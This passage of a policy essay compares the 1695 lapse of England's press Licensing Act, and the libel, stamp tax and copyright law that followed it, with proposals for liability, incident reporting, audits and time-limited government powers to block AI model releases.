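The Act had an end date, so press licensing ended when Parliament did not agree on a new system. If the Act had been permanent, the same disagreement could have kept it in force for years.

Opponents of licensing spoke more openly about principle once they had seen the press operate without it. After Parliament rejected another press bill in 1699, the MP William Cowper said that giving anyone the power to decide what was fit to publish was "contrary to the Liberty of a free people". There were twelve attempts to regulate the press by statute in ten years, starting with Clarke's bill, and the only one that succeeded dealt with blasphemy.

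### Printing after 1695

In his earlier book on censorship, Robertson put average output at 992 titles a year from 1662 to 1679, 1,536 from 1691 to 1694, and 1,896 from 1695 to 1700. By these figures, output rose by 23 per cent after the Act expired, but about 60 per cent of the total increase since the 1660s and 1670s came while licensing was still law.

Robertson's 2020 article, which counts every edition in the catalogue from any country, gives a higher average of 1,749 for 1691 to 1694. He calls this unusually high and attributes it to the revolution of 1688, which set off years of political and religious argument. The Toleration Act of 1689 also encouraged religious dissenters to publish.

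Politics continued to affect how many titles were published after licensing ended. From 1694 an election had to take place at least every three years, and each one produced pamphlets. In 1716 Parliament lengthened the interval to seven years. The number of titles fell by 30 per cent, from 3,001 in 1715 to 2,112 in 1718, even though licensing had not been restored. The government was also pursuing opposition writers after a failed rebellion in 1715, so the election law can't explain the whole drop.

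The location of presses is better evidence of the law's effect. The Act had confined printing to London, York and the two universities. A printer had set up in Bristol by May 1695, the month the Act expired, and others followed in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698. Barker, a historian of newspapers, finds no provincial papers before 1695 and more than twenty by the early 1720s. In London, the official *Gazette* had three lasting competitors by the end of 1695, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week.

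London's printing houses increased from about 45 to nearly 70 in ten years. Kazan gives a much steeper rise in presses, from 50 to 150. Kazan's starting figure looks too low, because 50 presses among 45 houses would mean that hardly any house had a second press, though the law allowed most of them two.

### Libel, taxes and copyright

The government could still punish people for what they printed. In May 1695 the Lords Justices, who governed while the King was abroad, declared that seditious libel remained a crime at common law. The historian Laurence Hanson, whom Deazley quotes, concluded that the secretaries of state had lost no powers. Robertson disagrees, because later that month the government's lawyers advised that officials could no longer search for presses under a general warrant and now needed specific information given on oath. Both could be partly right, since the secretaries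 kept issuing warrants to arrest suspects.

The punishments could be as severe as before. In 1720 the government executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old printer's apprentice, for producing a pamphlet in support of the exiled Stuarts. Parliament could also imprison printers for reporting its debates.

In 1712 Parliament also began taxing newspapers and pamphlets, the cheapest kinds of political writing, under the Stamp Act. Anyone who published a longer pamphlet without paying the tax lost the exclusive right to print it. Publishers soon found a loophole in the newspaper duty, which Parliament closed in 1725. A tax like this limits who can afford to publish or read a paper, even though no licenser judges its contents.

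The Stationers kept asking for protection, and in December 1709 a group of them complained that unauthorised reprints threatened their "utter Ruin" and discouraged writers. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) describes how Parliament changed the bill they wanted. The first draft treated a book as "undoubted Property" and set no time limit, but the final Act gave owners of existing books 21 years and owners of new books 14. After those 14 years, the right to a new book returned to its author, if still living, for another 14. Anyone could own a copyright, not just a Stationer. The Act also allowed free imports of books in Latin, Greek and modern foreign languages, and let people complain about unreasonable prices.

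Parliament meant the Act to protect an author if the Company's clerk refused to register a book, but a late amendment apparently gave the protection to the clerk. The historian John Feather thinks the Act left a few London firms in control of publishing. Deazley answers that it opened the trade to outsiders and was mainly a bargain to get useful books written. Book prices give Feather's view a little support. Robertson reports that around 1700 the real price of English books reached its lowest level since printing was introduced, and that it began to rise again shortly afterwards, perhaps because of the Act.

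Even so, the Statute of Anne let publishers recover the cost of a new book without helping the government police other books. The Crown and the Stationers had joined commercial protection to policing in the sixteenth century. Copyright and trade-secret law already protect AI companies' investments, so a safety licence need not offer them commercial privileges.

### AI rules that apply after the fact

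Some people in the 1690s thought punishment was a poor substitute for licensing. An anonymous writer quoted by Robertson warned in 1699 that the law might act only when "the Infection is propagated to a considerable Degree". In 1714 the Whig pamphleteer John Oldmixon gave a good answer for most printed matter. He wrote that pamphlets work slowly, that one often spoils the effect of another, and that the state can find the publisher.

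Regulators don't need the power to block AI releases when the harm has similar features. If a chatbot defames someone, the victim can identify the company, a correction can help, and a court can award damages. Liability also gives the company a reason to prevent the next case. It works less well if the victim has to prove that the company was careless, because the company holds most of the evidence. Making developers pay whether or not they were careless would solve that problem, but some losses would still be too large for them to pay. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

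Published safety frameworks can make carelessness easier to prove. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company skips a test it promised to run, its opponents can use that as evidence. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model, so publicity and the threat of lawsuits probably matter more.

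The California law also requires incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. How much this helps depends on how long the harm goes on. If officials have to step in to stop an attack, then roughly

harm = daily damage × (days to notice + days to report + days to stop)

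As an invented example, suppose an attack does $10 million of damage a day, the company notices after five days, and officials can stop it a day after they hear about it. If the company reports the attack fifteen days after noticing it, the damage lasts 21 days and totals $210 million. Reporting within one day cuts that to at most seven days and $70 million. A company that can shut off the attacker's access can reduce the damage further. If the attacker is running an open-weight model, there may be no way to stop the attack, and reporting promptly mainly helps to warn other possible victims.

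Outside audits can find problems before anyone is hurt. Illinois has put them into law, and a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, includes them too. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, how well it protects its model weights and what it does with unreleased models. Audits may be the better tool for addressing theft and internal use, which release licences don't cover. But an audit only produces information. If an auditor finds a serious danger the day before a launch, the company can still go ahead unless someone has the power to delay it.

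| Harm | What rules without a blocking power can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation or bad advice | Compensate the victim and make the company fix the product | Avoid the cost and delay of a lawsuit |
| Hacking through a company's own service | Shorten the attack and warn others | Protect the first victims |
| Accidents in testing or internal use | Reveal poor security and unsafe tests | Force a company to stop in time |
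| Hacking with an open-weight model | Help defenders prepare | Withdraw the model |
| A weapon that kills many people | Expose weak safeguards | Compensate the dead |

The case for stopping a release is strong only in the last two rows, and even there it depends on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. For the first row, a licence would add delay and give officials a chance to censor, while courts can already deal with most of the harm. The two middle rows mainly need audits, fast reports and an emergency power to suspend a model.

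### Limits on a power to block

The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary blocking power but leaves most of the details to Congress. Those details matter because some of the limits on the power, such as the time limit and court review, could weaken each other.

The Center uses "temporary" to mean that an order against one model expires, whereas under the Act of 1662 only the law itself expired. An AI law should probably have both kinds of time limit. Officials would then have to review a model again after rivals have caught up or the company has fixed a fault, and Congress would have to review whether the whole system works.

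The English experience suggests that the second kind can fail in two ways. One is a long or open-ended renewal, like the one in 1665 that turned a short experiment into a settled system. The other is renewal inside a larger bill, which the Lords tried in 1695. Congress does this too. In December 2023, it briefly extended Section 702, a disputed surveillance power, through the annual defence bill. A statute could fix a calendar date and require a separate vote, but a later Congress could change those rules, so they would work mostly by making it embarrassing to do so.

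If officials published their reasons, legislators could judge them when the date arrived. The Commons could list eighteen faults in the Licensing Act because anyone could read it, and because printers, scholars and importers could say what it had done to them. Congress couldn't write a similar list about the White House framework of August 2026, which is still secret. A useful public record would include which capability worried officials, what the test showed, how long the restriction lasted and what ended it. Officials could keep the test questions and the details of an attack secret.

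Short orders are hard for courts to review, as the 18-day controls on Fable showed. If every order lasted 30 days, officials could impose a new one each time the last expired, and each lawsuit might end without a decision. Congress could prevent this by letting courts rule on expired orders and requiring a judge's approval for a second order against the same model.

A congressional override would rarely work. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. A president who had restricted a model would presumably also veto a bill to release it.

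A better rule would end a restriction after, say, 60 days unless Congress votes to continue it, just as the Licensing Act expired in 1695 because Parliament did not renew it. The president would have to win a majority in both houses, instead of needing only a third of one house to block an override. But Congress might fail to act because it was busy or divided, much as the Licensing Act lapsed in 1679 during a fight about something else. Parliament revived licensing six years later, but Congress could not recall a model whose weights had gone online on the sixty-first day. For open-weight releases, the law could let a court extend the restriction for a short, fixed period if the government proved the danger, which would give Congress time to vote.
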